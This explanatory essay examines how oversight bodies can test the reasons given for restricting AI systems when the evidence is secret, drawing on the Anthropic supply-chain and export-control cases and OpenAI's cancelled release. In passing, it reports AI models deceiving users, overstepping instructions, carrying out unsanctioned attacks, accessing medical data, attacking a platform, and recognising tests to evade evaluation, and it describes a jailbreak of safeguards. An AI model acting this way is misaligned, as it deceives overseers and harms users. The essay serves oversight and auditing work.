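# How oversight bodies can check the reasons given for restricting AI systems when they cannot see all the evidence

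## Restrictions on AI systems, the reasons given for them, and who reviews them

A *restriction* is any measure by which a government or developer suspends, withholds, bans or limits an AI system or its use. For example, a defence ministry might forbid its contractors to use one company's models, or a company might cancel the release of a model that did badly in the company's own safety tests. The *stated grounds* for a restriction are the reasons the government or developer gives for it, in public or in a formal document.

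Part of the evidence behind the stated grounds is often secret. The *holder* is the party that has this evidence and controls who sees it. A *review body* is a court, regulator, auditor or evaluator, other than the holder, that judges the stated grounds. A restriction imposed on bad grounds takes a useful tool away from its users and can ruin a business. It may also hide a motive unrelated to safety, such as punishing a critic. But if the grounds are good and nobody believes them, pressure will grow to lift a restriction that protects people.

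### Three situations

Courts sometimes review a government's decision to restrict a developer's system. In March 2026 the US Department of Defense declared Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, a supply chain risk. This followed a clash over Anthropic's refusal to open Claude to mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). The department worried that a defence system built on Claude might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation, a month after a California judge had ruled for Anthropic in a parallel case. In a dispute like this, neither side has full knowledge of the case, because the government holds the military evidence and the developer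 knows far more about how its model works.

Developers sometimes withhold or suspend their own systems, and outsiders ask whether the stated reason is true. In late September 2026, OpenAI scrapped the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) relays the account of OpenAI's head of safety systems that the model had scored poorly on alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. By that account, the model was more prone to deception than earlier models and more inclined to overstep its instructions in pursuit of a task. OpenAI ran the tests and has the results. In November, OpenAI gave a less specific reason in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), writing that it holds back models like this one when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

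The developer may also offer an auditor a *safety case* for keeping, loosening or ending a restriction. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) both tie the argument to a particular way or context of deployment, so a safety case for a model that only a company's own staff can use does not carry over to a public release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* extends the idea to training. The company wants structured safety documentation before any frontier training run with reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) continues, though it calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it cannot yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

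Apollo Research, a laboratory that tests AI models for safety risks, is now examining claims of the sort that such a document would need. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reproduces the four claims that Apollo will assess at OpenAI:

- training gave the models no incentive to subvert their developers' intentions;
- strong tests do not bring out subversion;
- the models have not attempted it during use inside the company;
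- monitors would be able to detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

OpenAI describes the work as a complement to its safety cases, so Apollo is not assessing a finished safety case. The incentives also differ from those in the Astra decision. OpenAI lost a product launch by announcing that Astra had failed its tests, whereas a developer that submits a safety case usually benefits if the auditor believes it.

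All of these situations are hard because the party whose claim is under test controls the evidence for it, including when it is released and how it is worded. Anthropic (2026) says in its court brief that the Pentagon's determination, dated 3 March, reached the company on 19 March. The appeals court nonetheless found that the department had notified Anthropic promptly of the exclusion and the reasons for it, according to MeriTalk. Developers have similar control over what evaluators publish. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the non-profit evaluator METR wrote a private report for each participating developer, and the developers then approved which non-public information METR could disclose. None of this shows that the party holding the evidence is lying, because an honest party with a sound reason can reply that the details are confidential, just as a dishonest party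 with a poor reason can.

### Why holders keep evidence secret

Governments protect their sources, and publishing a finding may reveal that it came from an informant, an intercepted message or a foreign partner. When the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its letter cited national security authorities but gave no specific details of the concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*. An outsider cannot tell from such a letter whether a classified source exists.

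Some technical details are dangerous to disclose. For example, a full description of how a tester got past a model's safeguards would show others how to do it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, note that developers already withhold details of their threat models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons for this reason.

Unpatched software flaws raise the same difficulty, but only temporarily. Under OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), the company first reports a flaw privately to the software's maintainer and usually publishes it only with the maintainer's consent. Suppose a developer withholds a model, saying it is too good at finding such flaws. The best evidence for that claim is a list of the flaws, which the developer cannot responsibly publish until they are fixed.

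Trade secrets cover training methods, source code and other information that rivals would want. Personal data is another reason, since records of how people use a model contain their conversations, and records of an accident may contain more sensitive information. Jackson mentions an incident in which OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) accessed Australian government medical data. A complete log of it could well include patients' details.

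All of these reasons can be legitimate, but material is also commonly hidden to avoid embarrassment, which is not a legitimate reason. The material may show a careless test, a broken promise or a political motive. According to Jackson, OpenAI seemingly told officials nothing for weeks in the Australian incident. The need to protect medical records would not explain a delay in telling the government that kept those records.

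An outsider can rarely tell whether a holder hid a passage to avoid embarrassment or for a respectable reason, because finding out requires reading the passage. A holder may also have both motives. The log that reveals an unpatched flaw may also show that the developer ignored a warning, and the holder can then truthfully give the flaw as its reason for withholding the log. Public information rarely shows "whether negative findings were softened or withheld", as Brundage and colleagues put it.

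Apollo's terms with OpenAI are an attempt to deal with this. OpenAI may ask for *redactions*, the removal of passages from a document before someone else sees it, where the passages contain confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions. This safeguard is limited because OpenAI can still ask for the redaction of a passage that is both confidential and embarrassing.

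### Who reviews, and with what powers

Review bodies differ in what evidence they can force others to hand over and in what they can do afterwards. The table lists their usual powers; details vary by country and statute.

| Review body | What it can compel | What it can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Documents and testimony from the parties, within the rules on classified and privileged material | Whether a restriction is lawful; it can set a government's decision aside |
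| Regulator | The documents, tests or access that its statute names | Whether a developer has broken the rules; it may be able to seek fines or impose a restriction |
| Government test institute | Usually nothing; developers share models by agreement | Nothing binding; it reports findings to government, developers and sometimes the public |
| Private auditor | Only what its contract promises | Nothing binding; it gives an opinion |
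| Legislative committee | Witnesses and documents, where it has the power of subpoena | Nothing about an individual restriction; it can publish a report and propose a law |

A US court reviewing a government agency's decision normally works from the *administrative record*, the documents the agency had when it decided. The judge may examine secret documents in private (*in camera*), sometimes with only one side present or informed (*ex parte*), but does not test the model. A court also needs a dispute, and hardly anyone has a reason to sue a company for declining to release its own product. Internal safety evidence can still reach a court in other ways. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and that the state's attorney general counted 80 incidents that in his view showed a "loss of control".

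Regulators' powers depend on the statute. Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from the provider of a general-purpose model, evaluate the model, and ask the provider to restrict or withdraw it, and it can fine a provider that doesn't comply with that request. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act relies more on requiring developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. OpenAI (2026) lists both laws among the legal requirements it aligns its practices with.

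Government test institutes have technical skill but little authority. Brundage and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have tested models before release and found safety problems that developers then fixed. In September 2026, the UK institute published its finding that GPT-6 Astra, which was already on the market, carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models. The institute had no power to order the model's withdrawal.

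Private auditors may get closest to the evidence, on terms its holder has agreed to. Brundage and colleagues define an audit as both verifying whether a specific claim is true and evaluating a company's systems and practices against a standard. They find that developers grant access to non-public material through individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. They argue for more auditing, and their paper's contributors include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, which carry out such assessments. Even so, the recent agreements at OpenAI support their description.

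OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, announced agreements with those three organisations and a fourth, Goodfire. Depending on the assessment, they may see unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to the researchers responsible. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months. That is a large advance on the six days in total that three outside researchers had on site for the investigation after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July.

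The pilot also falls short of the "employee level" access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside researchers. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) says the pilot "appears much more restrictive". Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo for reasons of technical infeasibility, security risk or intellectual property, and that it selects the staff whom Apollo may speak to. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) Under these terms, an auditor can learn a lot about what the developer agrees to show. When the developer refuses a request, the auditor's main remedy is to tell its readers, if the contract allows that.

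Legislative committees are the least suited to judging a technical claim, but they can question officials and executives about their reasons for acting, under oath if necessary. In the US Congress, the majority party largely decides whether a committee issues subpoenas, so this review is weakest when that party supports the restriction.

### True, credible and lawful

A justification for a restriction can be true, credible or lawful without being all three, and people who argue about restrictions often confuse these properties. A justification is *true* if the facts are as the holder states them. It is *credible* if a careful reviewer ought to believe it on the evidence they have seen. It is *lawful* if whoever imposed the restriction had the legal power to do so on those grounds, followed the required procedure and had enough support to meet the legal standard.

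How credible a claim is therefore depends partly on who is reviewing it. OpenAI's engineers know what GPT-6.1 Astra did in testing, but a newspaper reader has to reason from the circumstances. Jackson notes that the decision to scrap the launch came just before OpenAI's developer conference, that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models, and that investors had been reacting badly to talk of safety problems. These facts count against the cynical explanation that the company wanted to make its technology look powerful. The British institute's findings about the previous version also make OpenAI's story more plausible. This is a decent case for believing OpenAI, and Jackson believes it made the right call, but the circumstances don't verify its account. He adds that the public must still take the company's word for what it does next with the same base model.

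A court can uphold a restriction on an AI system without finding that all the government's reasons for it are true. In the Washington case, the government abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate ClaudeGov, the version of Claude at issue, after deployment. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the court upheld the designation anyway, finding it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory push updates to it. The court also read the statute as not requiring hostile intent, which National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* calls a broad reading. The California judge found the parallel designation to be unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public statements, but this does not show that the product was free of risk, since a government can retaliate against a company whose product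 also carries some risk.

Judges widen the gap when they practise *deference*, which means giving weight to another body's judgement because of who made it, beyond the evidence the judges have seen. They may also focus on *procedural scrutiny*, checking how an agency reached its decision, and do little *substantive scrutiny*, checking whether its factual and evaluative claims are right or reasonable. In the case reported in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for its own conclusion that using Claude was a security risk. The headline is accurate, but a reader could easily take it to mean that judges had examined Claude and found it dangerous.

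## What a justification claims, and which parts can be checked without the secret evidence

When a government restricts an AI system and says that the system is dangerous, it makes several claims. It claims that something has happened or could happen, such as a user getting past the system's safeguards, and that the harm would be serious and go beyond what people can already do with other tools. It also claims that a milder measure would not have been enough, that the law permits this one, and that the danger is its real reason for acting.

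Each claim in a justification needs different evidence, and some of that evidence is public. A reviewer who treats the justification as a single claim may give up when they learn that part of the evidence is secret.

| Claim | What would test it | Who can obtain that evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | The original finding; a repeat of the test on the same version of the system; usage logs | The holder, the developer and anyone they admit |
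| Seriousness | A specialist's rating of the harm that could follow | Anyone who has read the finding in detail |
| Added danger | The same task, given to other available systems | Anyone who has the task and can use those systems |
| Need for this measure | Records of the talks beforehand; a comparison with milder options | Both sides of the talks; a court or committee that can compel them |
| Legal authority | The order, the statute and earlier official interpretations | Anyone, once the order is public |
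| Sincerity | Internal messages, sworn testimony, the treatment of similar cases | Mostly a court or committee; the public can compare similar cases |

The US export-control order of 12 June 2026 against Anthropic's models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is a useful case to try this on because the government published very little evidence for it.

### The order and who saw the evidence

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

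On 11 June, Amazon called administration officials about a report in which its researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards, according to unnamed sources in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours on 12 June trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model, but a source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. that day giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details.

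The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He required the company to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign person anywhere, and he threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to the Bloomberg story in News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including those on Anthropic's staff. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that night.

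Bloomberg, which saw a copy of the letter, reported that Lutnick gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026) says that Reuters read the same letter as a warning that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models. These readings are compatible because Lutnick named a kind of danger, by citing a regulation about goods reaching foreign military intelligence, but left out the facts that would show that these two models posed it.

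On 26 June, Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. He withdrew the whole order on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

Amazon's researchers saw their own prompts and the model's outputs. Anthropic says that the government gave it only verbal evidence, but Anthropic also reviewed a written report. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the first version of Anthropic's statement, copied that evening, which called this document "the report". The current version calls it "a report that we believe is the basis of the government's directive". Anthropic apparently could not be sure that it had read the evidence the government was relying on. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report because Anthropic sent it to her.

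The government may have had more evidence than Amazon's report. eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* reports that the White House asked the National Security Agency (NSA) to check Amazon's findings, and that the agency concluded that someone could remove the safeguards. If so, the NSA's results, rather than Amazon's report, would be the better evidence of what officials believed when they acted.

### What the bypass opened up

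Nobody disputes that Amazon's researchers found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards and led it to identify software vulnerabilities. The dispute is over how much more the same method could get the model to do.

Administration officials say that the workaround gave access to the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Anthropic, which had a great deal of money at stake, says that the method gave access only to routine defensive work and to none of the abilities that set Mythos 5 apart. Moussouris, who had less money at stake but reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents.

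A reviewer could settle much of this by testing whether the method works on the 12 June version of Fable 5 for tasks that only Mythos 5 can do. Anthropic could run that test, and so could a government laboratory with access to the old version. The public cannot, because the model that returned in July had different safeguards.

Anthropic's own account became less reassuring. On 12 June, Anthropic described a demonstration that found "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities". In a 30 June post, it added that in one case the model had also produced code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. The first statement came out within hours of the order, so the omission may have been innocent, but anyone who relied on it would have underrated the finding.

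People disagree less about how serious a given bypass would be. Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Few people would call a bypass minor if it gave the public all of that ability, or a national emergency if it only helped them with some simple, known flaws. So the seriousness depends mostly on how far the bypass went, which is disputed.

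### Two grounds from secret intelligence

Unnamed sources have suggested two further grounds for the order. One is that officials suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos, a claim that *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) attributes to a single source. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Semafor, which published the claim, could not establish what evidence the government had. Anthropic told Semafor that the White House had never raised Chinese access in their conversations.

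This claim can be partly checked even if the intelligence stays secret. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate bypasses. If officials had passed on an account name or a network address, the company could have searched its records for it. Officials might have withheld these details to protect a source, but a reviewer with a security clearance could have asked Anthropic about them without revealing the source.

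The other suggested ground is a classified test. At a Senate hearing on 11 June, Senator Mark Warner, citing the head of the NSA, said that the model had taken only hours to break into "almost all of our classified systems". SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says* includes a milder account that an unnamed official later gave the Associated Press. The official said that Mythos had found certain vulnerabilities within hours, in a joint exercise between Anthropic and US intelligence agencies, but had not necessarily been able to exploit them in that time. The NSA declined to comment.

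The Associated Press did not link this test to the order. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI reportedly breached ‘almost all’ NSA classified systems* linked the two and dated the test to the day before the order. The Associated Press gives that date for Warner's remark, so the apparent coincidence in timing may be a mistake. Tom's Hardware also notes that the journalist who first reported the quotation has rejected the claim that Mythos "hacked the NSA". The test was authorised, and the model worked alongside other tools in special simulated conditions.

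The link is still possible. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reports that an official said on the day of the order that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security apparatus, perhaps within weeks. That sounds more like a worry about weak government systems than about Fable 5's safeguards. If it was the real reason, a reviewer would ask whether the government had finished the hardening by 30 June. Published accounts of Lutnick's later letters mention safeguards and the risk that the models might be diverted to foreign military users, but not hardening.

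### Added danger compared with other models

A system's added danger is the difference between what someone can do with it and what they could do without it. A restriction can prevent only this added danger. If a foreign spy agency can get the same result from a model that stays on the market, withdrawing Fable 5 does not prevent that result, however alarming it looks.

This can be tested by giving the same task to other available systems. Anthropic did so with the tasks in Amazon's report and found that many less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities. These included its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic also gave at least eight models the one task that involved exploiting a flaw, and all of them, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration as Fable 5. The result for Kimi matters most because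 the legal ground for the order was foreign military intelligence, and Chinese agencies do not need an American licence to use a Chinese model.

A reviewer with Amazon's report could repeat this comparison on the same models without classified material. Independent replication would be useful because Anthropic chose the conditions. Anthropic's post omits the success rates and the number of attempts each model had. Without those figures, a reader can't distinguish a model that finds a flaw once in fifty tries from one that finds it every time, since both "could identify" it.

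The comparison is also narrower than it may seem. Anthropic compared what Amazon's researchers happened to get from Fable 5 with what other models can do. This doesn't show how much a determined attacker could have got from Fable 5 with the same method. The vulnerabilities were also already known, so descriptions of them may have been in the models' training data. Finding them is probably easier than finding flaws that nobody has reported.

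An administration official made a different comparison, telling Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set. More than 100 cybersecurity specialists disagreed, writing in an open letter to the government that the Mythos models are "quite good" at finding and weaponising flaws but "not uniquely good". On this point, Anthropic's own description of Mythos 5 as better than any other model supports the official more than it supports the company's defenders.

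So Mythos 5 may be unusually dangerous even though Amazon's bypass gave an attacker nothing new. If both are true, the case for the order depends on a prediction that someone would soon find a wider bypass. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* reports that Amazon's findings convinced officials that such bypasses were imminent. The worry is reasonable, and Anthropic had written that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak (one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities) eventually. But the company also said that its own staff, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours looking for one in Fable 5 and failed. A reviewer could interview these testers and ask how close they came. Their answers would be better evidence about the prediction than anything either side has published,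 and getting them would not require disclosing any intelligence source.

### Whether a milder measure would have worked

David Sacks, a White House adviser, defended the administration on the record, writing that officials had acted "reluctantly" after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "refused" to "fix the jail break or de-deploy the model", according to Reuters' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US crackdown, source says* (2026). A senior official speaking anonymously to Fox Business called the company's response reckless. Both complaints are about Anthropic's conduct, so they bear on whether officials could have expected a voluntary fix, not on how dangerous the model is.

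A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had never refused to fix anything. The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to. Politico reported that Amodei argued in several calls that the bypass was narrow, according to Nolan. An official who wanted the model taken down that afternoon could have heard this as a refusal, while Amodei could have thought he was still discussing whether there was a problem.

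Notes and messages from these calls would help to resolve the matter. Both sides presumably have some, and Congress could compel them to hand these over. On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House of Representatives sent Lutnick a letter with twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked, among other things, when the government had first raised its concern, whether it had shown Anthropic the factual basis, whether the company had had a chance to put things right, and what would make the department lift the requirement. The letter did not legally require him to answer.

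Outsiders can judge the order's breadth without these records. Lutnick restricted Mythos 5 as well, although the reported bypass concerned Fable 5's safeguards and only trusted partners had access to Mythos 5. He also cut off citizens of allied countries. Jimmy Goodrich, an export-control expert at the University of California, told Reuters that the order was "not well thought-out" and noted that it stopped even Anthropic's Canadian and British employees from doing research.

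Two weeks later, Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and the approved organisations, so a narrower order was workable by then. He wrote in that letter that appropriate safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Whether a narrower order would have been safe on 12 June is less clear. If officials had good evidence that a hostile group was already using the bypass, a broad order issued within hours is easier to defend. If they had only Amazon's report, they could probably have given Anthropic a few days to fix the problem.

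The eventual fix was a new classifier aimed at the behaviour in Amazon's report. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Moussouris had argued that nobody could meaningfully fix the bypass and that any attempt would only make the model worse for defenders. She was partly right, because Anthropic says the classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding, but it also says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Demanding a fix would therefore have been a milder measure, but it would still have made the model less useful for routine coding.

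### Legal authority

The legal claim is the easiest to check from outside, since the statute and regulations are public and the press obtained the letter. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm analysis, identifies two grounds. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) require a licence when there is an "unacceptable risk" of goods reaching military intelligence in countries of concern.

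Mayer Brown finds the use of both novel. The department had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its source code or its weights (the numbers that training produces), as controlled technology. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department advised companies that remote access to software in the cloud is not an export. Customers use Fable 5 through this kind of remote access. Congress is considering a bill to let BIS regulate remote access, which suggests that BIS does not yet have the power. The military intelligence rule concerns particular countries, but Lutnick's order covered every foreign person.

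In the government's favour, Mayer Brown thinks that the models' reported offensive abilities give the finding of "unacceptable risk" a factual basis in the public record. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that letters of this kind do not need the review by other departments that licence applications go through, according to S&P Global (2026). The four members of Congress had asked about a separate requirement, the consultation and public notice that the Export Control Reform Act prescribes for emerging technologies. A customer with employees in Canada has sued over the order, arguing among other things that it exceeds the department's authority.

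A court could decide most of these questions without seeing any classified evidence. The exception is the finding of "unacceptable risk", because the government may have secret evidence that strengthens it.

### Sincerity

Some critics suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic. The company was already fighting the Pentagon over its designation as a supply chain risk, and Sacks had often clashed with it. Kahn relates that an unnamed source told Axios that Anthropic had made matters worse by engaging Moussouris, whom the administration regarded as a "radical Democrat". A reviewer's political views have no bearing on whether a model is dangerous, so this remark is some evidence of a mixed motive, though it is second-hand and anonymous.

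Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute. Two facts make his denial more plausible. The warning came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that had little to gain from a false alarm, although one of Politico's sources said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. The administration also acted cautiously towards one of Anthropic's rivals, which on 26 June released new models to a small group of partners first, at the government's request, according to Mayer Brown. That was a request and not an order, so the treatment was not identical.

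Outsiders can also check whether the explanation changes. Sacks wrote in June about a bypass that Anthropic would not fix. In July, Kessler told the House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks" of spreading the model. Both accounts can be true if Amazon's warning prompted an evaluation. The evaluation's date would help test Kessler's account, which is much more convincing if officials wrote the evaluation before 5:21 p.m. on 12 June than if they wrote it afterwards.

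### Why lifting the order did not settle the matter

The withdrawal on 30 June was not necessarily an admission that the order had been a mistake, because Anthropic had added the new classifier by then and the department was judging a different product. Lutnick referred to the diversion risks "now presented" by the models, in a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, which leaves open what the risks were on 12 June. The administration can therefore say that the order forced a necessary repair, and Anthropic can say that it repaired something harmless to get its product back.

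The effectiveness of the fix is also less certain than press accounts suggest. CyberScoop reports that the classifier blocks the technique 99.9% of the time, which means one failure in a thousand, but Anthropic's post says "over 99%", which would allow almost one in a hundred. Both figures apply only to the specific technique in Amazon's report, not to bypasses in general.

The best evidence about the original order would be a test of the old safeguards, which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has carried out. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which issued the order. When a member of the House committee pressed Kessler on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he replied that assessment was CAISI's job. If Anthropic's account is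 accurate, the department acted against the product even though its own experts think highly of the old safeguards.

Such an admission would be more credible than a defence of the order from the same office. However, the words are Anthropic's, and the company wanted good relations with the department and had strong reason to describe the assessment warmly. Anthropic gives neither the date of the tests nor the standard CAISI applied. Even safeguards stronger than any competitor's can be too weak for a model as capable as Mythos 5. CAISI could clear up much of this by publishing its conclusion about the old safeguards in its own words, even without the technical details.

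### Would a severity scale have helped?

Anthropic argued that part of the trouble was the lack of an agreed way to describe how bad a bypass is. In its post of 30 June it proposed a scale, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale scores a bypass on four criteria:

- **Capability gain:** how far the bypass takes a user beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models.
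- **Breadth:** how many different offensive tasks it works for.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little skill and effort an attacker needs to turn it into an attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily someone can get hold of the technique.

Amazon's bypass would score low on capability gain if Anthropic's comparison tests are right. The two sides disagree about its breadth, since Anthropic calls it narrow and officials say it opened everything. It might well score high on the other two criteria. Anthropic's own representatives told officials that the technique was relatively simple, according to Axios, and the press had described it within days. Its discoverability score would thus have risen during the dispute without any change in the model.

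If Lutnick had been required to give these four scores, with a sentence of evidence for each, his letter would have been much easier to check. Anyone with Amazon's report could have tested the capability score on public models. Testing the breadth score would have required access to the original Fable 5, so CAISI or another trusted tester would have had to do it. Officials could have published all four scores without disclosing the technique.

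The proposal of 30 June would still have left room for disagreement. It has no rule for combining the scores, so two people could agree on all four and still disagree about whether a narrow, easy bypass is an emergency. It also doesn't set a score at which a government should act. The companies drafting it sell AI models, so a government might reasonably want someone else to do the scoring. More importantly, the scale rates only bypasses that someone has already found. Officials seem to have feared the next one, and a reviewer assessing that fear would need an estimate of how long Fable 5's safeguards were likely to hold against skilled attackers.

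## Degrees of access to evidence and the conclusions each allows

To judge how long Fable 5's safeguards would have held, a reviewer would need the model as it was in June, the records of the people who tried to break it, and time with those people. A reviewer can have plenty of one kind of access and none of another, so describing a review as "independent" or an auditor as "embedded" does not show which kinds they had.

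### Six dimensions of access

Reviewers' access varies in five ways. The first is access to the model. Some reviewers can only send it prompts and read its answers, while others can also read its internal states (the numbers it computes between a prompt and an answer) or inspect the data and tasks the developer trained it on. The second is access to documents, which ranges from a summary to a redacted report to the complete text. Reviewers who have raw records, such as logs of individual tests, can check the documents against them. Reviewers also differ in whether they can interview staff, how much time they have, and how freely they can publish.

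Suppose a developer withholds a model and says the reason is that the model often deceived users in testing. For each kind of access, the table gives a conclusion a reviewer could draw and a stronger one that would still be unjustified.

| What the reviewer gets | Justified conclusion | Unjustified conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the withheld model | It deceived users in some of our own tests | It would be honest in situations we did not test |
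| The model's internal states | It probably recognised some tests as tests | It would deceive users after release |
| Training data and tasks | Some training tasks rewarded deception | Those tasks caused the deception in the tests |
| A summary of the test report | The summary fits the company's public statements | The tests were well designed |
| A redacted report | The visible reasoning supports the decision | The hidden passages contain nothing that weakens it |
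| The complete report | The redactions hide nothing that would change the conclusion | The figures match the test logs |
| Raw test logs | The logs contain the deceptions that the report counts | The company handed over all its logs |
| Staff interviews | The people we met describe the results as the report does | Nobody at the company disagrees |
| Three weeks | We found no obvious error | The findings will hold after the next update |
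| Permission to publish, subject to the company's veto | This reviewer reached this conclusion | No other reviewer reached a worse one |

Limited access is usually better for confirming a danger than for ruling it out. A few hundred prompts may be enough to establish that the withheld model deceives people. If those prompts reveal no deception, the model may still be deceptive, because the reviewer may have chosen the wrong prompts or the model may have recognised the test and behaved well, which evaluators call *evaluation awareness*. So a review body that can only query a model can sometimes confirm the factual ground for a restriction, but it should be cautious about calling that ground false or declaring it safe to lift the restriction. Checking that a model deceives users more often than its predecessors did requires more access, because the reviewer has to run the same tests on the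 predecessors.

Interviews can uncover facts that are not in any log, such as who objected to a decision. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that interviews and whistleblower programmes can verify a wide range of claims about models and how companies develop them. They were writing about agreements between states but think many of the same methods would work for domestic regulation. Interviews provide weaker evidence when the company picks the interviewees.

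Findings also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues use the term *configuration drift* for changes to the filters, tools or instructions around a model, which can alter its risk even though the model is the same. The new classifier on Fable 5 was one such change. Brundage and colleagues also warn that auditing only a company's most visible system can miss a riskier one elsewhere. This matters when a developer cancels a release, because its staff may keep using the model.

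### Four levels of assurance

An auditor needs a way to tell readers how much they can rely on a conclusion. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four "AI Assurance Levels". Each level includes the access granted at the levels below it.

| Level | Duration | Main access | Example of a conclusion | What the audit can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that only skilled testers can bring out; any deliberate concealment |
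| 2: moderate | Months at least | Some model internals; samples of training and test logs; unredacted safety cases; staff from several departments | The auditor reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3: high | Several years | Full internals of all models; internal messages about safety; authority to examine any system or decision | The auditor can see all major training runs, and computing records rule out a secret one above an agreed size | Collusion between several parties; tampering with the monitoring itself |
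| 4: very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; inspection of hardware; several independent teams; unannounced visits | The company is keeping to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion |

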